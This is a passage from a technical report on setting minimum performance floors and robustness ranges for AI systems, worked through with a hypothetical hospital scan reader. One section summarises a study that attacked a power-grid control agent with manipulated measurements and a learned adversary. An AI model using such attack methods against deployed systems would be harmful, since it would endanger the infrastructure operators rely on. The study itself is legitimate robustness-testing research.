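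Both incidents lead to eight extra missed bleeds, so if all missed bleeds do equal harm, the area measures the harm to patients correctly. But the hospital also has to decide whether to keep using the tool, which depends on how well it would do without it. Suppose its radiologists, working unaided, would miss 10% of bleeds, the same level as the floor. Switching the tool off during the 2-day incident would have avoided six missed bleeds, which is equivalent to 30 point-days of brittleness at 20 bleeds a day. Switching it off during the 10-day incident would have led the hospital to miss two more bleeds than it did with the tool on. Brittleness therefore has a practical meaning when the floor equals the performance of the fallback, but its meaning is less obvious for other floors.

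Brittleness also has an equal-area problem. With a 90% floor, thirty days at 89% and two days at 75% both give 30 point-days. A specification that must distinguish between them needs a limit on time spent below the floor as well as a limit on the area. Poulin and Kane describe both kinds of threshold as underexplored and point out that they may change during an incident.

### Why an average curve can hide every failure

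Engineers often simulate the same disaster hundreds or thousands of times, randomly varying which parts break and when. Many then average performance at each moment and present the result as the expected curve. Poulin and Kane warn that this curve may not resemble any of the simulated ones, and that most metrics calculated from it will be wrong.

Suppose ten hospitals use the same scan reader, and over 20 days each has one 2-day drop to 75%, with no two drops overlapping. On any given day, nine hospitals are at 95% and one is at 75%, so the average is 93%. The average curve shows a 20-day dip to 93%, which stays above the 90% floor, even though every hospital spent two days 15 points below that floor.

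Averaging does not change the area, since 20 days at 2 points below nominal make 40 point-days, the same as at each hospital. But the averaged curve has the wrong depth, duration and brittleness, so a supplier who monitored only the average across its customers would report no breach.

Poulin and Kane recommend calculating the metric for each curve and then showing the distribution of the results. One group they cite tested a water network against 12 kinds of disruption and reported the shortest and longest recovery times from 5,000 simulations. Other researchers extend threshold adherence in the same way, by estimating the probability that a system stays above its critical level and recovers in time. None of the ten hospitals stayed above the floor, which a buyer would want to know.

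### A composite score with a critical level

Power grids often produce resilience curves with no clear stages, because when part of a grid fails, operators bring in electricity from elsewhere while demand and wind keep changing. *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves* (Yeligeti, Gils and Nowak, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), presents a score for such curves. The score needs no milestones between the start and end of the period, and it includes a critical level that the user sets.

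The score applies to performance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully satisfactory. It is the product of four parts:

*R* = e^(−*L*/*T*) × ½(*m*^*c* + 1) × e^(−*B*/[*T*(1 + *c*)]) × *r*

Here *L* is the area of lost performance and *T* is the length of the period, so the first part falls as the average loss grows. The second part depends on *m*, the lowest performance, and *c*, the critical level. The third depends on *B*, the time spent below *c*. The last part, *r*, is 1 if performance has fully recovered by the end of the period and 0 if it hasn't. Yeligeti and colleagues multiplied the parts so that a good result on one couldn't easily make up for a bad result on another.

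For the scan reader, dividing each sensitivity by 95% sets nominal performance to 1 and the floor to about 0.95. Over a 30-day period, the 2-day drop to 75% scores 0.86 and the 10-day dip to 91% scores 0.97, even though the two incidents have equal areas.

The score still can't replace a floor. One day at 89%, just below the floor, scores 0.95, while 29 days at 91%, above the floor, score only 0.94. A hospital that ranked tools by this score could prefer a tool that had broken its specification to one that hadn't. Yeligeti and colleagues intend the score for comparing large numbers of simulated responses, and they say its absolute value means little unless compared with another value or the two extremes.

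Requiring full recovery would also cause two problems. If the scan reader were back at 94% sensitivity after 30 days, well above its floor, it would score 0, the same as a tool still at 50%. A fully repaired tool could also fail this condition by chance, because a hospital with 20 bleeds a day estimates sensitivity from few cases.

Yeligeti and colleagues tested the score against human judgement in February 2023. They drew eight invented curves and showed researchers two at a time, asking which was less resilient. To keep the survey short, they split the 28 possible pairs between two questionnaires, which received 22 and 19 responses. One standard way of turning such votes into a ranking gave the same order as the score, while another tied two curves that the score separates.

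The researchers then resampled the responses 5,000 times to see how stable the match was. The survey ranking matched the score's ranking in 55% to 58% of the samples, and in about 40% it differed only because those two close curves swapped places. But most respondents worked on energy systems, many at DLR itself, and most didn't consider themselves experts on resilience. The survey also can't be used to set the critical level, which Yeligeti and colleagues leave to the analyst, with zero as the default.

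They also ran three earlier metrics on the eight curves, and no two of the four metrics produced the same ranking. One earlier metric ranked the curve that the survey had placed last above another curve that also fell to zero. That metric assumes performance falls, stays level and then recovers, so the last-placed curve's level stretch and quick recovery raised its score.

### Power grids, gas sensors and household robots

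Researchers have begun to draw resilience curves for AI systems too. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) studied an agent that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines in a power grid. The agent learned by trial and error from a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. They tested it on a simulated grid with 14 connection points and averaged the results over 35 episodes, each covering up to 28 simulated days (8,064 five-minute steps).

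Tjhay and colleagues disturbed the data the agent received and left the grid itself alone. They did this in three ways:

- Random faults deleted or distorted individual measurements, for about 30 minutes each on average.
- A second program made small changes to the measurements at every step, calculated to make the agent's best action look less attractive.
- A third program learned by reinforcement which disturbances did the most damage and when to use them.

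They compared the agent's reward under disturbances with its reward in the same situation without them. Their metrics included the area between the two reward curves, the time until reward reached its lowest point, and the time from there to its next high point.

The learned attack was the most damaging. It cut both the total reward and the time before the grid failed to less than 30% of their undisturbed levels, whereas the other disturbances mostly left them above 90%. The curve metrics make it look less severe. Under the learned attack, the lost area was 109 per 1,000 steps, compared with 146 under random faults introduced with a 40% chance at each step. The time to the lowest point was 424 steps, slightly shorter than for any other disturbance, and declines were the least frequent. This is probably because an episode ends when the grid fails, so the metrics leave out the weeks of operation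 that the agent never reached. A specification that relied on these metrics would need a separate limit on total failures.

Tracking how closely the state of the grid matched its undisturbed state, a different performance measure, showed more of the damage. By this measure, Tjhay and colleagues found that recovery took an average of 1,057 steps (more than three and a half days) under the learned attack, compared with averages of 288 to 452 steps under the other disturbances.

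The agent had finished training before the test, so it recovered without repairing itself. Each action's effects on the grid carry over to the next, so even a fixed agent's performance can fall and then recover through later actions. A scan reader handles each scan separately, so it can't recover this way.

Tjhay and colleagues set no performance threshold. They left it to future work to choose thresholds with grid operators and use them to decide whether an AI system is safe to certify. They did justify one limit on the disturbances. Calculated changes could alter a measurement by at most 10%, because an earlier study had reported that the grid's usual data checks can't detect changes up to that size. This is a sensible way to set one limit of a robustness range, since the agent has to handle any changes the checks miss.

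In contrast, *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) used a performance threshold. It presents a software package that calculates resilience metrics from any record of performance over time. The paper demonstrates the package on models that identify gases in a pipe from sensor readings, which gets harder as the sensors age. This distribution shift builds up gradually, without a sudden disaster.

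Koenig and colleagues compared four models. One learned from early data and never changed. Another retrained on each previous batch of readings. The other two were different types of model within a system that manages its own retraining. With the threshold at 80% accuracy, the unchanging model was below it throughout, while the other three stayed above it until near the end. Time below the threshold therefore clearly separates the unchanging model from the rest. However, Koenig and colleagues give no reason for choosing 80%. They say the metric is useful when stakeholders have set a threshold, but no stakeholders had set one for the demonstration.

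Metrics that depend on finding individual dips were less reliable. RESMETRIC can find dips by looking between successive peaks, or by fitting straight lines to the curve to identify stretches of steady performance. For one of the self-managing models, the line-fitting method found only one dip, so Koenig and colleagues couldn't calculate its "antifragility", meaning how much a system's resilience improves from one disruption to the next. Under both methods, the model that never changed had the highest antifragility, although it was also the least accurate. They call this unexpected and conclude that the measure needs more work. For a safety specification, improvement between dips doesn't show whether performance is ever good enough.

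*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) covers ten systems that control simulated household robots, mostly using language models. The robots attempted 400 tasks, such as finding and moving objects, while the researchers disturbed the instructions, the objects and the surroundings. The researchers also measured recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and risk needed to recover from a disturbance, relative to the work that remained. Reflexion and CoPAL had similar success rates, 56.3% and 55.8%, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but completed only 38.5% of its tasks.

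Attempts to improve one measure often made another worse. Adding feedback to help a robot recover cut its average recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but also lowered its completion score under stress from 0.887 to 0.819. A change meant to help under heavy stress raised that score from 0.833 to 0.917, but increased the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

The same paper comes closest to measuring a robustness range. It sets limits on five quantities: task progress, completion of the task's separate conditions, recovery cost, stability and safety violations. Together, the paper calls these limits a "minimal acceptable task contract". For each quantity, the researchers divide the measured value by the limit, or the limit by the value where lower is better, so a ratio below 1 means the robot has broken that limit. The margin is the smallest ratio minus 1. They then increase the stress to find the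 highest level at which the system remains acceptable, which they call its stress capacity. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPAL had the highest stress capacity, at 0.85, and AgentEvolver had the lowest, at 0.21.

For the scan reader's Model A, with the share of new-protocol scans as the stress and the 10% miss rate as the only limit, the stress capacity is 60%, the share at which the model reaches its floor. Stress capacity depends on the limits chosen, and the paper gives neither the values of its five limits nor the reasons for them. The researchers also calculate it in a way that shouldn't be used for a safety-critical system. They replace the smallest ratio with the average of several of the lowest ones, so that a single bad ratio doesn't decide the result. Suppose a robot's safety ratio is 0.8, meaning it has broken the safety limit, and its next lowest ratio is 1.3. The average of the two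 is 1.05, so the margin is positive and the stress level counts as acceptable.

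## Choosing the performance measure and the baseline

A resilience curve shows a single performance measure, so whoever writes the specification must first choose one. They could use the scan reader's miss rate over all bleeds, but another reasonable measure could lead to a different conclusion about whether the tool has degraded too far.

### The tool or the whole service

A patient comes to harm when the hospital misses a bleed, which isn't the same as the tool missing one. Radiologists also read the scans, so they may find a bleed the tool missed or dismiss one it flagged. Suppose the tool misses a share *m* of bleeds, radiologists overlook a share *a* of those, and they wrongly dismiss a share *b* of the bleeds the tool flags. The hospital's own miss rate is then

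*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

If *a* is 40% and *b* is 2%, the hospital misses 3.9% of bleeds when the tool misses 5%, and 5.8% when the tool misses 10%. If the tool stays at 5% but radiologists come to trust it and overlook 80% of the bleeds it misses, the hospital misses 5.9%. That is about as bad for patients as a doubling of the tool's miss rate, even though the tool's own results haven't changed.

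The hospital's miss rate is closer to what matters, but it also depends on staffing and workload, so a bad month isn't enough to decide whether to withdraw the tool. It makes sense to measure both. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored more than 500 image classifiers. They warn that safety is a property of the complete system and its setting, so scores for models alone can't establish it.

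Poulin and Kane sort the performance measures used for infrastructure into three types. Availability measures describe how much of a system works, such as the number of working cranes at a port. Productivity measures describe how much service it provides, such as the number of ships served. Quality measures describe how good the service is, such as how long ships wait. For the scan reader, these could be the share of scanners connected to it, the number of scans it reads each day and its miss rate.

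Infrastructure researchers mostly use availability, which is usually the easiest type of performance measure to model. For AI it can be badly misleading, because a tool that labels every scan clean is still fully available and processes every scan.

Something similar, though much milder, happened to Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made it worse for some users between March 4 and April 20, 2026. Engineers lowered the assistant's default level of reasoning, a bug made it repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief hurt its coding. The assistant kept responding throughout. Other software that used the same models directly was unaffected, so testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

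At first, Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests, and they struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. When they later ran a broader set of tests on the instruction to be brief, one test showed a 3% drop. The reduced reasoning was a deliberate trade between two quality measures. Tests had shown slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade. A minimum capability level would have given the engineers a limit to check the trade against. Anthropic does treat poor quality as a failure in its own right, and it published the incident report *Model output quality* (2025) on the status page where it also announces outages.

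### Averages, subgroups and serious errors

Models A and B both pass a 10% limit on the average miss rate. If each scan protocol has its own 10% limit, A fails from the first day and B passes.

In a 30-day month, the hospital sees 600 bleeds, 60 of them on new-protocol scans. Each model misses 30 bleeds on average. A misses 8.4 of the new-protocol bleeds and B misses 5.7, but B misses 2.7 more of the others. At the current mix, the subgroup floor therefore doesn't reduce the total number of missed bleeds, but it limits how much worse the tool may be for one group of patients than for the rest, and how much worse average performance will get if that group grows.

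ISO's draft standard on statistical methods requires developers to test each part of a network's domain against a separate threshold. They must also justify how they divide the domain, since a convenient division could hide a weak spot.

The patients for whom a model performs worst may belong to a group that nobody thought to define. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method for finding such groups. The user chooses a proportion *q* of patients, and the method finds the group of that size with the highest average error. The user also chooses which characteristics may be distributed differently in that group and which must have the same distribution as among all patients.

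In a medical example, Subbaswamy and colleagues first let all the patients' characteristics vary, and the worst-off group had a very different mix of ages from the full sample. They then let only the ordering of tests vary, which kept the mix of ages the same. This separates a change in how doctors work from a change in which patients they see. The method can't go beyond the data. For example, records from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care.

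If scans differ only in their protocol, Model A's miss rate in the worst-off group is

4% + 1% / *q*

for any *q* of at least 10%. That is 14% for the worst-off tenth of patients, 10% for the worst-off sixth and 6% for the worst-off half. With a floor of 10%, A passes if the specification protects the worst-off sixth and fails if it protects the worst-off tenth. The size of the group is therefore as much a part of the specification as the floor itself.

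Setting separate floors for many groups makes false alarms more likely, partly because each group supplies fewer cases. With only 60 new-protocol bleeds a month, a Model B with a true miss rate of 9.5% would still show a rate above 10% in about one month in three by chance. Each added floor is also another chance for a false alarm. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a month is 40% with ten groups and 64% with twenty. A hospital could demand stronger evidence before each alarm, but it would notice real declines later. It seems better to set floors for a few groups where there is reason to expect trouble, such as patients scanned on new equipment, and to monitor the others without an automatic withdrawal rule.

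Some missed bleeds also do much more harm than others. Suppose that in a month one tool misses 40 small bleeds and 1 large one, while another misses 20 small and 5 large. The second tool misses fewer bleeds, 25 against 41. But if a large bleed counts as much as ten small ones, the first tool's misses add up to 50 and the second's to 70, so the first tool is better. It is better whenever a large bleed counts as more than five small ones.

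Infrastructure researchers have no settled way to choose such weights. Among the studies that Poulin and Kane reviewed, one gave electricity twice the weight of water, and another used a factor of nine but acknowledged that this needed research. One group asserted that weights had little effect on its recommendations, but two others found that weights changed the results.

Weighting can also hide rare disasters. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. Their safety score is

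1 − (chance of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure rare, severe failures, but the same thing can happen within the safety score. A separate limit on the most serious errors, such as missed large bleeds, avoids this.

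### Absolute and relative floors

For the scan reader, an absolute floor of 10% and a relative floor of 5 percentage points above nominal are initially the same limit, because nominal is 5%. Both can mislead when the cases become harder or easier.

Suppose 80% of bleeds are large and 20% are small. The tool misses 2% of the large ones and 17% of the small ones, or 5% overall. Radiologists working unaided would miss 4% and 34%, or 10% overall. Then a nearby clinic starts referring patients with suspected small bleeds, and small bleeds rise to 60% of the total. The tool now misses 11%, which puts it below both floors, although it detects each kind of bleed as well as before. But unaided radiologists would miss 22%, so withdrawing the tool would double the number of missed bleeds.

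The tool can also get worse without breaching either floor. If the hospital stopped seeing small bleeds, the tool should miss only 2% of the remaining bleeds. Its miss rate could quadruple to 8% and still satisfy both floors.

One remedy is to adjust nominal performance for the current mix of cases. The expected miss rate would be 11% in the first situation and 2% in the second, so a permitted rise of 5 points would give limits of 16% and 7%. The tool would pass in the first situation and fail in the second. But an adjusted limit alone would let the tool miss 16% of bleeds, so the hospital should keep the absolute floor as well. If the tool breaks only the absolute floor, the cases have become harder, and the hospital should compare the tool with its fallback on the same cases or add a second reader. If it breaks only the adjusted limit, the tool itself has got worse and needs repair.

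Infrastructure engineers face the same problem when they divide performance by a reference value to normalize it. Poulin and Kane distinguish three kinds of reference value. The table applies them to the scan reader after the clinic's referrals begin, when the reader's sensitivity is 89%. The table assumes that small bleeds usually make up 30% of bleeds at that time of year.

| Normalization | Reference | Value for the scan reader | Result |
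|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Fixed | Sensitivity at validation, 95% | 0.937 |
| Exogenous | Varies over time but ignores the disruption | Usual sensitivity for the month, 93.5% | 0.952 |
| Endogenous | Responds to the disruption | Sensitivity expected for the current mix, 89% | 1.000 |

On this scale, the 90% floor is 0.947. The tool therefore fails under static normalization and passes under the other two. As Poulin and Kane point out, a change in the reference can matter as much as a change in performance, yet some publications don't state which reference they used.

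An exogenous reference suits regular variation, such as daily traffic or seasonal illness. An endogenous reference is often fairer, but it can hide a real loss. Three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had only half as many electricity customers as before. A utility in such a region can appear to have recovered fully if an analyst stops counting people who have left for good. Similarly, radiologists might stop sending difficult scans to an AI tool that they no longer trust. Its miss rate would improve because it was reading fewer difficult scans. A productivity measure, such as the share of all scans the tool reads, would show the drop in use.

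Corso et al. and Rabanser et al. both measure robustness as performance under changed conditions divided by ordinary performance. The ratio helps separate robustness from accuracy, but it can favour weak systems. A tool whose sensitivity falls from 60% to 57% scores 0.95, while one whose sensitivity falls from 95% to 88% scores 0.93. Poulin and Kane cite a comparable result for traffic. Los Angeles had worse delays than Jacksonville on ordinary days but was more resilient to disruption. A ratio can also make a decline look small. When the scan reader's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, its sensitivity ratio is still about 0.95.

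Sometimes nobody knows what performance is attainable after a shift. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient LLM-Empowered Semantic MAC Protocols via Zero-Shot Adaptation and Knowledge Distillation*, faced this problem in simulated wireless networks, where a neural network coordinates which devices transmit. When more devices join, the neural network has to retrain, and the best possible rate of successful transmission for the larger group is unknown. With a known target, resilience is the average over time of

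min(actual performance / target performance, 1).

When no single target is set, Kim and colleagues calculate the resilience score for every target in a plausible range and take the average, which they call meta-resilience. They used it to decide when to switch from a language model, which adapts immediately but coarsely, to a retrained neural network. Using the language model first and then the retrained network scored about 21% higher than retraining alone.

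Suppose the scan reader's sensitivity settles at 88% after a shift, and the best attainable level could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Its meta-resilience is then 0.97. Widening the range to 75% to 95% raises the score to 0.99, because the tool already exceeds all the added targets. Meta-resilience is therefore useful for comparing responses to the same shift if someone fixes the range beforehand. It can't replace a floor, because 88% is below the 90% floor whatever the range. A floor also doesn't require a known target, because the hospital can compare the tool with its fallback without knowing how good a repaired tool might be.

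### Steadiness, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Besides finding bleeds, a tool may need to give steady answers, state its confidence accurately and recognize scans unlike those it was built for. A limit on the miss rate would cover these properties only if they always rose and fell with accuracy.

Corso and colleagues tested this on three tasks: identifying animals in photographs, land use in satellite images and cancer in tissue samples. They measured accuracy on familiar data, robustness to shifts in the data, robustness to deliberately misleading inputs, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. They compared each model with others trained similarly, so that differences between training techniques wouldn't create correlations. For most pairs of properties, one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models more robust to shifts also tended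 to be better calibrated. Corso and colleagues caution that the relationships could differ for models that are better or worse than theirs.

Rabanser and colleagues found similarly uneven progress in agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, but the models still often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another. On one of the two sets of tasks, some of the most recent models were worse than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

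ISO's published standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers only some of these properties. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking whether a neural network meets a requirement, and they end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Besides stability, or steadiness of output, the standard describes three properties to check:

- Sensitivity here means how much the output varies with the input, not the share of bleeds found.
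- Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output most, and whether they are sensible ones.
- Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly could end up in a particular state, such as a collision.

The list includes neither calibration nor the detection of unfamiliar inputs. According to the standard, developers also verify local properties more often than global ones. A local proof might show that a network still recognizes one photograph of a car when it is rotated by up to 5 degrees, but the proof doesn't cover other photographs. Global guarantees are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A single pixel in a head scan has no clear meaning, so formal methods can support a claim that the system is stable on particular scans, but they can't replace measuring the miss rate.

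A property needs its own floor if someone relies on it and the miss rate wouldn't reveal its loss. Consistency often doesn't need one. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. Four successes out of five score 0.36, but an agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the best possible. A hospital that reads each scan once can rely on the miss rate, but one that compares successive scans to see whether a bleed is growing needs a limit on how much the tool's measurements vary when the bleed hasn't changed.

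Calibration needs a floor if radiologists use the tool's stated probabilities, for instance to decide which scans to read first. Suppose the tool gives 60 scans an average probability of 95%, and 90% of them have bleeds. It gives another 40 scans an average of 60%, and 45% of them have bleeds. The gaps are 5 and 15 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of scans, is 9 points. This is the expected calibration error, which Corso et al. and Rabanser et al. both use.

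A tool that gave every scan the hospital's overall rate of bleeds would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so besides a low calibration error, the specification should require scans with bleeds to receive higher probabilities than scans without. Poor calibration alone may not justify withdrawing the tool. Corso and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a simple adjustment to stated confidence after training, generally improved calibration without changing any of the models' answers.

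A separate floor is most justified for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, because a tool that does this can pass an unusual scan to a radiologist before making an error. ISO's draft allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to an operator, in which case developers may need to test how well the system detects when to do so. The floor needs two numbers: the share of unfamiliar scans the tool must hand over, and the share of familiar scans it may hand over needlessly. Corso and colleagues instead used a measure that covers every possible cutoff, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't set the single cutoff a hospital needs. They also found that four detection methods could give substantially different results for the same models, so the specification should name the method as well as the kinds of unfamiliar scan.

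### When no single task defines performance

An AI that reads scans has one main job, but a general-purpose agent might answer a customer, issue a refund and then search the web. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that AI has no standardized performance metric, so developers judge a system by its results on tasks relevant to its purpose. Choosing those tasks is therefore part of setting the minimum acceptable performance.

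*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two sources of variation. An evaluator first draws a task from those the agent might meet, and the agent's attempts at the same task may then differ. An average success rate can hide the difference between these sources. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half its tasks and never at the rest, while another has an independent 50% chance on every attempt. Both average 50%, but with three attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds at least once on 50% of tasks and the second on 87.5%. The first succeeds all three times on 50% of tasks, and the second on 12.5%. The chance of at least one success is the better measure if someone can check the results and ask for another attempt, but the chance that all attempts succeed matters more if each one takes effect immediately.

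Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most agents handled the technical faults and format changes well, but many were sensitive to rewording. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, mostly on the customer-service tasks.

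Other researchers found errors in 24 of the customer-service set's original 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the scoring key. On the corrected set, the agents' accuracy rose significantly and their calibration improved. The faulty key could make an agent that was confident and right look overconfident, so an operator could have withdrawn it because of mistakes in the test.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different scaffolds lead to similar rankings of the same models, and reports reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the set of tasks. A model that meets a performance floor in one scaffold may therefore not meet it in another. The paper also projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise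 the reliability of rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. But a performance floor depends on a model's score, which can change even if its ranking doesn't.

An agent can also complete its task and do damage along the way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring everything the agent does during a task as well as the final result, and testing whether agents that act on the outside world can recover from failures. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to normal use, but they don't suggest specific values. They argue that the requirements should depend on how independently the agent works. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The operator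 should therefore record how much human review an agent's floor depends on, and set a new floor before reducing that review.

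## Estimating how much change the system tolerates

Once the hospital has chosen a performance measure and a floor, it has to work out which changes in its scans would raise the miss rate enough to bring performance down to the floor. For Model A, one such change is a rise in the new protocol's share of bleeds from 10% to 60%. That figure took one line of arithmetic because only the protocol varied, and there were only two protocols. Patients, scanners and working habits can change in more ways than anyone could list, so statisticians have developed methods that search over many shifts at once.

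### Fixing the shift or fixing the floor

Many of these methods start from a shift of a given size and find how bad performance could get. If the hospital expects the new protocol's share to rise to at most 60%, the worst miss rate is 10% for Model A and 7.5% for Model B. Other methods start from the floor and find the smallest shift that would reach it, as the 60% calculation did. Yu and colleagues point out that the two approaches solve the same problem with the objective and the constraint swapped.

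The two approaches need different information from the user, though. A user who fixes the size of the shift has to predict how much the data will change. *Robust Validation* (2020) shows how to estimate that size from existing data, but a hospital about to install its first scanner of a new type has no data on that change. A user who fixes the floor has to say how much error is acceptable. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) argue in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* that this is easier, because people can draw on past data and their knowledge of the field. They compare their approach to research on smoking. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible because an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it away.

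### The smallest shift that reaches the floor

Namkoong and colleagues call the size of the smallest such shift the system's stability. (ISO uses the same word for the steadiness of a network's output.) They define it as

I_y(P) = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }.

*P* is the distribution of cases at validation, and *Q* is any other distribution the system might meet. *R* is the expected error on a case, E_Q[R] is its average over the cases in *Q*, and *y* is the floor. The condition after the colon keeps only distributions whose average error is at least *y*, and "inf" takes the one closest to *P*.

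KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. If cases fall into a few kinds, with shares *p*ᵢ in *P* and *q*ᵢ in *Q*, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. When the new protocol's share rises from 10% to 60%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75 nats.

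| New protocol's share | Divergence from today's mix | Model A's miss rate | Model B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.04 nats | 6% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 0.31 nats | 8% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 0.75 nats | 10% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 2.30 nats | 14% | 9.5% |

Model A's stability at a 10% floor is therefore 0.75 nats. No mix of the two protocols brings Model B to the floor, so by convention its stability is infinite.

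A divergence in nats can be interpreted in terms of chance. In a random sample of 20 bleeds from today's mix, the probability that 12 or more are on the new protocol is below e^(−20 × 0.75), or about 3 in 10 million. A larger divergence makes it less likely that chance alone would produce a sample like the shifted data.

With many kinds of cases, nobody could check every possible *Q*. Namkoong and colleagues use an equivalent formula, known as the dual, which requires a search over only one number, λ:

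I_y(P) = sup { λy − ln E_P[e^(λR)] }, taken over all values of λ.

"Sup" here means the largest value. The closest distribution that reaches the floor is an exponential tilt of the original one:

Q(x) = P(x) × e^(λR(x)) / E_P[e^(λR)].

The tilt shifts probability toward cases *x* with higher expected error, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger λ gives a steeper tilt, and we choose the λ that brings the average error to exactly *y*. For Model A, λ is about 26. The expected error is 0.10 higher on a new-protocol bleed than on an old-protocol one, so the tilt multiplies the odds of the new protocol by e^(26 × 0.10), or about 13.5. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:2, which gives the new protocol a 60% share.

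### Why R must be an expected error

The hospital could instead use the raw outcomes, with *R* equal to 1 for a missed bleed and 0 for a detected one. The smallest harmful shift would then double the rate of missed bleeds from 5% to 10%, without changing the protocol or the patients' recorded features. Its size is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95), or 0.021 nats. This is the same for Models A and B, and for any other model that misses 5% of bleeds, so it adds no information beyond the average miss rate.

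In their work on prediction, Namkoong and colleagues therefore average the errors over patients who share certain features, *Z*:

R(Z) = E[error | Z].

For the scan reader, *Z* is the protocol, and *R* takes the values 4% and 14% for Model A. Someone has to choose *Z*, and that choice can determine the result. If the hospital included no features in *Z*, every bleed would have an expected error of 5%, and both models would appear infinitely stable. If *Z* were detailed enough to distinguish every patient, *R* would again be close to the raw outcomes.

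Nobody observes *R* directly. With two protocols, a hospital can estimate it by counting the misses in each group. With many features, Namkoong and colleagues train a second model to predict the errors of the model they are evaluating, so any mistakes in the second model affect the estimate.

### Tests on queues and health surveys

Namkoong and colleagues first applied the measure to a simulated queue with one server and three types of job. A job's cost grew with the square of the time it spent in the system. They compared three policies: a learned policy, a simple rule that weighs the cost of waiting against the speed of service, and first come, first served. They set *y* at about twice the learned policy's average cost.

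| Policy | Average cost | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Learned policy | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The learned policy had the lowest average cost but was slightly less stable than the simple rule, and the gap widened as *y* increased. The researchers then simulated five shifts, including gradual and sudden surges in arrivals, slower service and cyclical demand. The simple rule coped much better than the learned policy, as expected from the stability scores.

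Their other test used a US health survey. Three models predicted whether low-income people had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. The researchers used only 2015 data to train the models and calculate their stability, letting the distribution of ten core variables change in the stability calculation. They set *y* at an error rate of 44%, roughly three times the models' ordinary rate.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability (nats) |
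|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

In data from later years, up to 2018, LightGBM got much worse and the other two models held steady. LightGBM had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, whose distribution changed. The stability measure therefore flagged the model that failed, which the average error in 2015 could not have done. But the sizes of the gaps between stability scores were misleading, because the random forest scored much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, yet later performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. A hospital could use it to raise doubts about a model, but shouldn't assume that a model with 0.7 nats of stability will tolerate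 a 0.6-nat shift in something the analysis left out.

They also proved that stability is harder to estimate when the tolerated degradation is large. For moderate values of *y*, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. Beyond a certain point, the error shrinks more slowly as *y* increases. If it shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4), for example, halving it takes 16 times as much data. No other estimation method can do substantially better. The proofs concern costs with no upper limit, such as those of waiting in a queue, so the exact rates don't carry over to a miss rate, which can't exceed 100%.

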